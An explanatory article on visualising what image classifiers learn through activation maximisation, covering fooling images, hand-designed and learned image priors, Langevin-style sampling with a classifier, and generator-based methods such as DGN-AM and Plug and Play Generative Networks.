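# Sampling class-specific images with a learned image prior to see what a classifier has learned

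## Classifiers and the images that maximise a class score

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training rather than on rules a programmer wrote, so reading the code doesn't show what a network has learned about goldfish. One way to find out is to generate pictures that the classifier scores highly as "goldfish" and look at them. Without guidance, this search rarely produces anything recognisable, so since 2016 researchers have often guided it with a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. The best-known combination is the Plug and Play Generative Network of 2016–2017, and newer ones use diffusion models.

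### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so an image 227 pixels on a side, the input size of several networks in this literature, has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. The network passes these through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the unit's activation. The early layers are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The last few are often fully connected, so each unit draws on the whole picture.

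AlexNet, the 2012 network that most of the early work examined, has eight layers and about 60 million weights. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a close relative of AlexNet in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. They found first-layer filters for edges and blobs of colour, and units in later layers that responded to faces, flowers or text.

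The final layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

A class becomes more probable when its own logit rises or when the other logits fall. If a network with three classes gives logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probability of the leading class is about 94%. If its logit drops to 4 while the other two drop to −3, its probability rises to 99.8%, although the direct evidence for the class has weakened. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the difference matters when maximising it.

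### Changing the image instead of the weights

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error on a labelled photograph. It starts at the output and goes back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus, and the training program then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The calculation need not stop at the weights. Carried down to the input, it gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel value, which is to say how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. These derivatives together form the class gradient. A researcher can freeze the weights, start from a blank or random image $x_0$, and move the pixels a small step $\epsilon$ along the class gradient, many times over:

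$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial S_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this technique activation maximisation and stated it as an optimisation problem. For unit $i$ in layer $j$, with activation $h_{ij}$ and fixed weights $\theta$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

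The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the magnitude of the image. Without it, the search could often raise the activation by turning up the contrast. Their networks were small and were trained without labels, on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. They began with random pixels and rescaled the image after every step. For each unit, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly irregular function of the image and could easily have had many peaks.

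A network that trained without labels may still contain a unit that responds to cats, but nothing marks which unit that is, and finding it takes a separate set of labelled images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a network with labelled training data from ImageNet, where each unit of the last layer belongs to a known class. They looked for an image $I$ that solves

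$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit, and the second term penalises large pixel values, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. The resulting pictures contain recognisable fragments such as dog faces and fox ears, often repeated across the frame.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. Maximising the probability also gave them poor images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, reports the same experience but leaves open the possibility that the softmax is simply harder to optimise through. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the unit for "impala", perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune note in *Understanding Neural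 Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). The logit is therefore the better target for finding out what excites a unit, while the probability is better for finding out what distinguishes one class from the rest. Logits remain common. Zhu and Cangelosi, in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), used them for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that uses attention to relate patches of the image to one another.

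One way to see what a unit responds to is to run a large photo collection through the network and keep the pictures that excite the unit most. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons to synthesise images instead. First, the photographs should resemble the training data, and an outsider may not know what those data were. Second, the space of possible images is so vast that even a suitable collection may lack many informative ones. Third, a real photograph contains many things at once (the paper's example is a lawn mower on grass), so it is unclear which of them the unit responded to. However, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges, a photo collection shows the whole range of things that excite a unit, weakly or strongly, whereas optimisation tends to return a single extreme example.

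### Fooling images

An unconstrained search for images that maximise a class score can produce images that look nothing like the class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped for recognisable pictures, but found unrecognisable images to which networks assigned a class with 99.99% probability. Their main tool was a gradient-free evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps the best-scoring one for each class. It fooled a digit classifier in fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool when the algorithm mutated pixels independently. After 20,000 generations, the median probability across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, though 45 classes had passed 99%. When the algorithm instead evolved small pattern-generating programs, which favour symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88% in 5,000 generations. Gradient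 ascent on the softmax output produced another kind of fooling image, also with 99.99% probability.

Many of these pictures contain features of their target class. The image for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. When the researchers erased some copies of a repeated element, the probability often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. Some of the patterns also carry over between networks. About a fifth of the images evolved against GoogLeNet received the same top label from AlexNet, compared with the one in a thousand expected by chance. Fooling images therefore hold information about what the classifier responds to, but people find it very hard to read.

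Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to classifiers learning $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, which only requires drawing boundaries between classes. In a space of more than 150,000 dimensions, the region on the "starfish" side of every boundary can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a high "starfish" probability however little it resembles a photograph. A model that also represented $p(x)$, the plausibility of the image whatever its class, could give such images a low $p(x)$. In 2014 no generative model could handle data as varied as ImageNet, so they could not test the idea.

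Retraining with fooling images as an extra class made the ImageNet network harder to fool. The median probability that a new round of evolution could reach fell from 88% to 12%. The digit classifier, however, was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before. *SPOOF* (2025) repeats the evolutionary attacks on modern convolutional and transformer classifiers and finds that they still work, with a transformer, ViT-B/16, the easiest to fool. Retraining again gave only partial protection.

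Images from gradient ascent tend to fill with fine, high-frequency texture, and the reason is not settled. Yosinski and colleagues hypothesise that later layers give fine detail larger weights because it would otherwise have little effect. Natural images contain much more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones, and the team measured an average first-layer activation of 90 for the five coarsest edge filters, against 5.4 for the five finest. The larger weights would also multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, so fine detail would grow fastest. *Feature Visualization* puts more emphasis on layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, since these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though both effects could contribute.

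### Hand-designed priors

Researchers usually respond by restricting the search to images that look at least somewhat natural. An image prior, written $p(x)$, is any model or rule for judging which images are plausible, whatever their class. The early priors were simple hand-designed rules that researchers applied alongside the gradient steps.

| Prior | What it does | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
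| L2 decay | Shrinks all pixel values by a constant factor at each step | A few extreme pixels dominating the image |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours every few steps | High-frequency patterns |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | High-frequency patterns, in favour of smooth patches |
| Jitter | Shifts the image at random before each gradient step | Patterns that excite the unit only at one exact position |
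| Clipping | Sets pixels with small values or little effect to zero | Clutter around the main object |

Each rule has side effects. Blur softens real edges along with the noise. Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, brought to this problem, adds up a term of the form

$$\left((x_{v,u+1}-x_{v,u})^2+(x_{v+1,u}-x_{v,u})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

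over all rows $v$ and columns $u$. With the standard exponent $\beta=1$ they found isolated spikes in their images, because the penalty depends on how much the brightness changes in total and not on how abruptly. Raising $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes and made the images blurrier. Jitter was kinder, and gave larger and crisper structures.

The rules work better together than alone. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings for decay, blur and clipping, and picked four that complemented one another. They judged that a viewer could guess the class from a set of the resulting images in nearly every case. Such rules are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which are directions in a network's activations meant to represent single concepts. *Probing the Probes*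 (2025) uses random rotation, scaling and cropping for a similar purpose. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies class visualisation to a transformer that classifies tissue samples, but cautions that the images are not faithful reconstructions of how the network decides. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places more recent methods such as MACO and VITAL in the same family, optimisation with regularisation.

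The hand-made rules in the table control only local properties, namely the range of a pixel and its difference from its neighbours. An image for "bell pepper" may therefore be smooth and well coloured but still show pieces of several peppers scattered over the frame. The classifier may have learned only the shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the whole pepper, and a search that changes pixels one by one can add another patch of skin more easily than it can assemble a single pepper. Nguyen and colleagues raise both possibilities in their 2019 survey, and the images alone are not enough to tell which is right. Yosinski and colleagues had suspected in 2015 that the priors were too weak, and proposed learning a better one from data.

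### Learned priors

A generator is a network that works in the opposite direction to a classifier, taking a short list of numbers, the latent code $h$, and producing an image $G(h)$. In the generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, the code has 4,096 numbers. With a generator, activation maximisation can search over codes instead of pixels. The class gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs, and the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. In this setup, the network under study is called the condition network.

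To make a generator's output realistic, researchers often use adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. One is the generator. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and learns to estimate the probability that a given image is real. The generator's weights change so as to make the discriminator err more often, the discriminator's weights change so as to err less, and the two improve in alternation. A pair trained this way is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial training" means training a classifier on deliberately misleading inputs, which is a different procedure.)

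A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the network predicts, until a clean picture remains. Many diffusion models also accept a text prompt that influences what appears. *DEXTER* (2025), a system for explaining classifiers, generates its images with an existing model of this kind, without changing the model's weights.

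A learned prior makes the images much better but harder to interpret. In 2014, the fooling images from AlexNet consisted of textures and repeated parts, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took as a sign that such networks tend to learn local features rather than the global structure of objects. Two years later, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator to produce images of whole, well-formed objects from a close variant of AlexNet, and concluded that the classifier had captured global structure. It may have, and the pixel search may have failed to bring it out. But the generator had learned from photographs of whole objects and could have supplied the structure itself. *Feature Visualization* describes this as a general drawback of learned priors, since the more photorealistic an image is, the less clear it may be whether its contents came from the classifier or the prior.

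## Combining an image prior with a classifier

Bayes' theorem puts hand-designed rules and learned priors into one framework. Let $p(x)$ be the image prior and $p(y=c|x)$ the probability that the condition network assigns to class $c$ for the image $x$. The plausible images of class $c$ then follow the distribution

$$p(x|y=c)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y=c|x)}{p(y=c)}\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y=c|x)$$

The denominator is the overall share of the class among the prior's images. It is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images are more probable. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, built their samplers on this product and described it as a product of experts, in which each factor acts as a soft constraint and an image needs a reasonable value from both. For the class "starfish", the product is low for a fooling image because the image is improbable under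 the prior, and low for a good photograph of a bus because the classifier gives "starfish" a low probability.

One way to sample from this product is to draw an image from the prior, pick a label at random according to the classifier's probabilities, and keep the image if the label is $c$. The kept images follow exactly the distribution above. But with 1,000 equally common classes, this method discards 999 of every 1,000 images, and it requires a prior that can be sampled directly. Gradients provide a more direct way to find images of class $c$.

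Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With the sign reversed, that sum is the energy of the image:

$$E(x)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y=c|x)$$

Probable images have low energy, and the direction toward lower energy is the sum of the prior gradient, $\partial \log p(x)/\partial x$, and the class gradient, $\partial \log p(y=c|x)/\partial x$. The two gradients can come from separately trained networks, so a researcher can swap in another classifier without retraining the prior. The phrase "plug and play" in the title refers to this ability to swap classifiers.

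### From Metropolis–Hastings to a three-term update

Following the energy downhill leads to one image at the bottom of a valley. Sampling the whole distribution takes a method such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a long chain of images, each a random modification of the one before. Write $\pi(x)$ for the target distribution, here $p(x|y=c)$. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, in its simplest form, repeats three steps:

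1. Propose a new image $x'$ by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the current image $x$.
2. Compute the ratio $\alpha=\pi(x')/\pi(x)$.
3. Move to $x'$ if $\alpha$ is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability $\alpha$, and stay at $x$ for another turn if the move fails.

In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. But unguided steps in a space of 150,000 dimensions nearly always make an image worse, so the steps have to be small and the chain mixes slowly. Computing the acceptance ratio also requires $p(x)$, at least up to a constant factor, which many image priors can't provide. A denoising autoencoder, for example, gives only the gradient of $\log p(x)$.

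The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) deals with the slow mixing. It adds a push towards higher probability to each proposal:

$$x'=x+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log\pi(x)+N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $N(0,\sigma^2)$ stands for a fresh draw of noise. Since the proposal now favours some directions, $\alpha$ must also compare the chance $q(x'|x)$ of proposing the move with the chance of proposing its reverse:

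$$\alpha=\frac{\pi(x')\,q(x|x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x'|x)}$$

According to *Metropolis-adjusted interacting particle sampling* (2023), the best step size in high dimensions is one at which the chain accepts about 57.4% of its proposals. The algorithm still needs the value of $\pi$.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore drop the accept-or-reject step and take every proposal. They call the result MALA-approx, and statisticians know it as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. As the steps shrink, $\alpha$ approaches 1, so a chain with small steps would have rejected few proposals anyway. The price is that the chain settles on a slightly wrong distribution, with an error of the order of the step size, as *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains. A one-dimensional Gaussian target $N(0,1)$ shows how large the error is. Its gradient is $-x$, so with a step size $\epsilon=\sigma^2/2$ the update is

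$$x_{t+1}=(1-\epsilon)\,x_t+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,z_t,\qquad z_t\sim N(0,1)$$

The chain's average is correct, but its variance settles at $1/(1-\epsilon/2)$ instead of 1, which is 5% too large for $\epsilon=0.1$ and double the correct value for $\epsilon=1$. *Optimizing Irreversible Perturbations of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2026) also gives a correct mean and a biased covariance for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. Natural images are far from Gaussian, so the formula doesn't apply to them. For images, the only evidence is Nguyen and colleagues' observation that moderate step sizes gave reasonable samples.

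They also appeal to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that skips the reject step and gets part of its randomness from computing gradients on random subsets of the training data. The analogy is loose because an image sampler with frozen networks draws no such subsets and has to get its randomness from the noise term.

Splitting $\nabla\log\pi$ into its two parts, and giving each part its own weight, produces the update at the centre of this literature:

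$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\nabla\log p(x_t)+\epsilon_2\nabla\log p(y=c|x_t)+\epsilon_3 z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is again a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a plausible picture of no particular class. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards a higher probability of class $c$, and the $\epsilon_3$ term adds the noise, so that the chain visits different kinds of picture. The class stays fixed throughout, because labels are discrete and small steps rarely cross the wide improbable region between a clear picture of one class and a clear picture of another.

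Strictly, the derivation requires $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=\epsilon_3^2/2$. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate weights worked better. If $\epsilon_1$ still matches the noise and only $\epsilon_2$ differs, the chain has a slightly different target:

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y=c|x)^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$$

This ratio $\beta$ is the guidance strength. If the classifier gives two equally plausible images probabilities of 90% and 45% for the target class, the chain visits the first twice as often as the second at $\beta=1$ and four times as often at $\beta=2$. Noise that doesn't match $\epsilon_1$ also sharpens or flattens the whole distribution.

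### Older methods as special cases

Most earlier methods of maximising a class score correspond to particular choices of $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3)$. Plain gradient ascent, which produces fooling images, uses $(0,1,0)$. Keeping the prior term but assuming a uniform prior, under which every array of pixels is equally plausible, has the same effect because the gradient of a constant is zero.

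L2 decay is $(\lambda,1,0)$ with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that prior is $-\|x\|^2/2$ and its gradient is $-x$, which gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,x_t+\frac{\partial\log p(y=c|x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used is an example of such a prior, although they differentiated the logit. They started from an all-zero image and added the average training image at the end. Under their prior, the average of 1.2 million photographs is therefore the most plausible image, and other images are less plausible the further they are from it.

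Some other hand-made rules, such as total variation, have a formula that can serve as $\log p(x)$, but jitter does not. For rules without a formula, Nguyen and colleagues replace the decayed image $(1-\lambda)x_t$ with $r(x_t)$, where $r$ is whatever operation the researcher applies. A search over a generator's latent code uses the same update with $h$ in place of $x$.

All of these methods set $\epsilon_3=0$. Without noise, the search climbs to a nearby peak and stops, so only a different starting point can lead to a different image. The peak may also be unlike typical samples from the distribution. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it. With $d=100$, fewer than one sample in a million falls within half that distance of the centre, and an image has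 over a thousand times as many dimensions.

### Logit, softmax or log-softmax

Let $l_j$ be the logits and $s_j$ the softmax probabilities. A researcher can take the class gradient in three ways.

| Quantity | Gradient with respect to the image |
|---|---|
| Logit, $l_c$ | $\nabla l_c$ |
| Softmax, $s_c$ | $s_c\left(\nabla l_c-\sum_j s_j\nabla l_j\right)$ |
| Log-softmax, $\log s_c$ | $\nabla l_c-\sum_j s_j\nabla l_j$ |

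The update uses the gradient of $\log p(y=c|x)$. A classifier represents $p(y=c|x)$ by its softmax output, so this is the gradient of the log-softmax, which Nguyen and colleagues used in their experiments.

The softmax gradient is the log-softmax gradient multiplied by the class probability $s_c$, so at every image the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. A search usually starts where $s_c is tiny, perhaps 0.001 or less with 1,000 classes, so the softmax gradient almost vanishes there. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this, rather than the presence of the other classes' logits, explains the poor images that Simonyan and colleagues got from the softmax. The algebra supports this, because the log-softmax gradient contains the same other logits and works well. A search can still raise the log-softmax by lowering the other classes' logits, but this is intended in a Bayesian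 sampler, because an image that fits two classes equally well is weak evidence for either.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares softmax and log-softmax gradients in the related task of drawing heatmaps of the image regions that matter to a decision. The results looked alike, with few exceptions. This makes sense because a heatmap depends mostly on relative gradient sizes, which a common factor of $s_c$ doesn't change. In a sampler, the factor does matter because it changes the weight of the class gradient relative to the prior gradient.

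The logit gradient differs because $l_c=\log s_c+\log\sum_j e^{l_j}$, so ascending the logit means ascending the sum of the log-softmax and a term that is the same for every class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) interprets $e^{l_c}$ as an unnormalised joint density of image and class, which makes $\sum_j e^{l_j}$ an unnormalised density of images, a kind of prior hidden inside the classifier. On this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more probable under the classifier's implicit density for class $c$, $p(x|y=c)$. The paper's hypothesis is that gradients are easier to interpret when this class density is close to the true one. If that's right, it could explain why ascending the logit gave decent pictures before anyone had a learned prior. Adding an explicit prior to the logit would then count an image's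 plausibility twice.

However, ordinary training doesn't determine this hidden prior. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can greatly change the logit gradients without changing any probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modifies a classifier in this way. The classifier's logit-based heatmaps then tended to look the same for every class, while its softmax-based heatmaps did not change. An image that maximises a logit may therefore show something that doesn't influence any of the classifier's decisions.

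In *DAM*, Tan (2024) used a diffusion model as the prior and compared all three gradients. The classifier identified 3D objects, such as aeroplanes and chairs, from point clouds.

| Gradient | Samples classified as the target | Score for representativeness and diversity (minimum 1) | Distance from real shapes (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| Softmax | 99.7% | 1.13 | 0.011 |
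| Log-softmax | 61.5% | 1.78 | 0.009 |

The log-softmax gave the most varied and realistic shapes, but the classifier failed to recognise more than a third of them. These results are modest evidence for the theory. The softmax gradient points the same way as the log-softmax gradient and is never longer, so the algebra gives no reason to expect the softmax's higher success rate. Tan's diffusion model also received the class label as an input, so the prior was already generating images of the class before the classifier had any effect.

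### An example in one dimension

Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$. The prior is $N(0,1)$, so values near 0 are ordinary and values above 3 are rare. The classifier's probability for class $c$ is

$$p(c|x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-1)}}$$

which is 50% at $x=1$ and rises steeply around it. The prior gradient is $-x$ and the class gradient is $4\,(1-p(c|x))$.

At the starting point $x=0$, the class probability is 1.8%, the class gradient is 3.93 and the prior gradient is zero. With $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=0.1$ and no noise, the first three steps move $x$ to 0.39, 0.72 and 0.95. Progress then slows because the prior gradient pulls back more strongly as $x$ grows, while the class gradient shrinks as the class probability rises. The two gradients balance where $x=4\,(1-p(c|x))$, near $x=1.21$, where the class probability is 70%. Tripling the weight of the class gradient moves the balance to $x=1.49$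 and raises the probability to 88%.

Without the prior, nothing opposes the class gradient, which is positive everywhere, so $x$ grows without limit, though more and more slowly. At $x=5$, the one-dimensional equivalent of a fooling image, the classifier gives the class a probability above 99.9999%, while the prior produces a value that high about three times in ten million.

The other two gradients do worse here, even with the prior. If the competing class has a logit of zero, the logit of $c$ is $4(x-1)$ and its gradient is always 4. A search using this gradient settles at $x=4$, a value that samples from the prior exceed about three times in 100,000. The gradient of the softmax probability starts at only 0.07, and the search stalls near $x=0.11$ with a class probability under 3%.

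Adding matching noise turns the search into a sampler. The sampled values average about 1.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Nearly three in ten fall below 1, where the classifier gives the class a probability of less than 50%. A correct sampler should produce these doubtful cases, because values between 0 and 1 are so common under the prior that many remain even after weighting by the classifier.

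### The smallest departure from the prior

Bayes' theorem justifies the product when the score is a class probability. It doesn't cover a hidden unit or an SAE feature, whose activation isn't a probability, and it doesn't justify a guidance strength other than 1. Zhou and colleagues published an argument in 2026 that covers both these activations and other guidance strengths.

Let $s(x)$ be any score, such as the activation of a unit. Suppose one wants a distribution $q$ of images whose average score is at least $m$, but which otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior $p$. Zhou and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

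$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ favours images that $p$ makes rare. The solution is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the score:

$$q_\beta(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive it, attach a Lagrange multiplier $\beta\ge 0$ to the condition on the average score and another, $\lambda$, to the condition that $q$ integrates to one:

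$$\mathcal L=\int q\log\frac{q}{p}\,dx-\beta\left(\int q\,s\,dx-m\right)+\lambda\left(\int q\,dx-1\right)$$

At the optimum, a small change in $q$ at any single image $x$ leaves $\mathcal L$ unchanged. This requires

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}+1-\beta s(x)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for $q(x)$ gives $p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$ times a constant. To confirm that this is a minimum, substitute $q_\beta$ into the definition of the divergence. For any $q$,

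$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_q[s]-\log Z(\beta)$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only for $q=q_\beta$. The second term is at least $\beta m$ for every $q$ that meets the target. So if $q_\beta$ has an average score of exactly $m$, no other distribution that meets the target is closer to the prior. This $\beta$ is easy to find because the average score of $q_\beta$ rises with $\beta$, at a rate equal to the variance of the score. If the prior already meets the target, $\beta$ is zero.

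If $s(x)=\log p(y=c|x)$, the exponential becomes $p(y=c|x)^\beta$, and $q_\beta$ is the distribution that the three-term update targets when $\epsilon_1$ matches the noise. Bayes' theorem is the case $\beta=1$. Nguyen and colleagues adopted separate weights because they worked better, but this result also justifies them, since each guidance strength gives the distribution closest to the prior among those with the same average log-probability.

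A common alternative is a hard threshold, which keeps only the prior's images that score above some cutoff. Picking the top-scoring photographs from a collection works roughly like this. At the same average score, a hard threshold can never be closer to the prior than the tilted form, because the tilted form has the smallest divergence from the prior of any distribution with that average. For example, with the prior $N(0,1)$ and the score $s(x)=x$, tilting reaches an average of 2 by shifting the bell curve to $N(2,1)$, at a divergence of 2.00. A threshold reaches the same average by keeping only values above 1.57, the top 5.8%, at a divergence of 2.85.

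Thresholds are also unstable. Raising the threshold even slightly makes some previously possible images impossible, which makes the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one infinite. Zhou and colleagues measured the practical effect on a toy prior of four Gaussian clusters in the plane, with a score between 0 and 8 that depends on the direction from the centre. They used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

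| Average score | Distance from prior, threshold | Distance from prior, tilted | Shift when the target rises by 0.08, threshold | Same shift, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The tilted form stays closer to the prior and changes less at every level. Samples from the threshold form also cluster near the cut-off. At an average score of 7, 1.9% of them lie within 0.05 of the cut-off, compared with 0.8% of the tilted samples that score above it.

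The theorem assumes that the requirement is stated as an average. A tilted distribution can meet an average by mixing strong examples with weak ones. In the bell-curve example, 2.3% of its samples score below 0, the prior's average. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if every picture must excite the unit, the hard threshold gives the distribution closest to the prior.

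## Generators and autoencoders as the prior

Hand-designed rules give only a crude prior gradient. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over the codes of a generator, whose outputs excluded many implausible images. Later that year they added an autoencoder, used its corrections in place of the prior gradient, and called the result a Plug and Play Generative Network (PPGN). Both systems use a generator from a separate project on reconstructing photographs from a classifier's internal activations.

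### A generator that inverts a classifier

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) studied how much information about a photograph the deep layers of AlexNet retain. They ran photographs through the network up to a chosen layer and trained a generator to recover each photograph from that layer's activations. Later work relied most on fc6, the first of AlexNet's three fully connected layers. Cutting AlexNet off after fc6 gives an encoder $E$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a code $h=E(x)$ of 4,096 numbers. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the generator $G$ learns. The generator passes the code through three fully connected layers, reshapes the result into a 4 × 4 grid, and doubles the grid's width and height six times to reach 256 × 256 pixels.

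Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{img}=\|G(h)-x\|^2,\qquad L_{feat}=\|C(G(h))-C(x)\|^2,\qquad L_{adv}=-\log D(G(h))$$

Here $C$ is a comparator, a fixed network that turns each image into a set of features. Its best version was AlexNet up to pool5, the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real.

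A pixel loss on its own gives blurry pictures because the code doesn't record where every blade of grass was, and the average of all the possibilities minimises the expected squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate this with a pattern of black and white stripes. Measured pixel by pixel, a plain grey image is half as far from the pattern as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width, although the shifted stripes are obviously the better copy. The feature loss tolerates small shifts, but many unnatural images have nearly the same features as a given photograph, so it doesn't prevent high-frequency noise. The adversarial loss penalises images that the discriminator can tell apart from photographs.

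Removing the losses one at a time confirmed this account. Without the adversarial loss, the reconstructions were very noisy. Without the feature loss, they were sharp but showed objects that were not in the photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blurry average could satisfy the two remaining losses. Without the pixel loss, the method still worked, but training was less stable and the image borders had artefacts.

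The errors below are for reconstructions from fc6. An error of 100% is what one would get by picking another photograph at random.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in features |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator, all three losses | 55% | 48% |
| Gradient search with a hand-designed prior (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |

Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed each reconstruction back through the encoder and generator several times. The picture hardly changed, whereas with a generator trained only on the pixel loss it soon drifted from the original. The best PPGNs depend on the picture staying stable because they encode their own output at every step.

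### Searching over codes

Nguyen and colleagues took these generators ready-made and used them for activation maximisation, in a method they called DGN-AM (deep generator network for activation maximisation). It looks for the code

$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\; S_c(G(h))-\lambda\|h\|$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of the target class and $\lambda=0.005$. The penalty is small, and a second restriction did more for the images. The search clips each of the 4,096 numbers to the range $[0,3\sigma]$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that number across real photographs. The lower limit is zero because fc6 sets negative activations to zero. The upper limit excludes activations much stronger than photographs usually produce.

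Clipping considerably improved the images, but it is a primitive prior because it limits each number in the code separately. It still allows combinations of numbers that no photograph would produce. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the penalty, step size and number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images, so some of the realism comes from selection by eye. High activation doesn't explain the realism, since they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

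The choice of layer to invert made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues used the same classifier to compare generators that invert the third and fifth convolutional layers with ones that invert the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Convolutional codes typically gave fragments repeated across the frame, while fully connected codes gave coherent objects, and fc6 worked best. The convolutional codes did worse even though they preserve more of a photograph. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's tests, images reconstructed from pool5 had a pixel error of 43%, against 55% from fc6.

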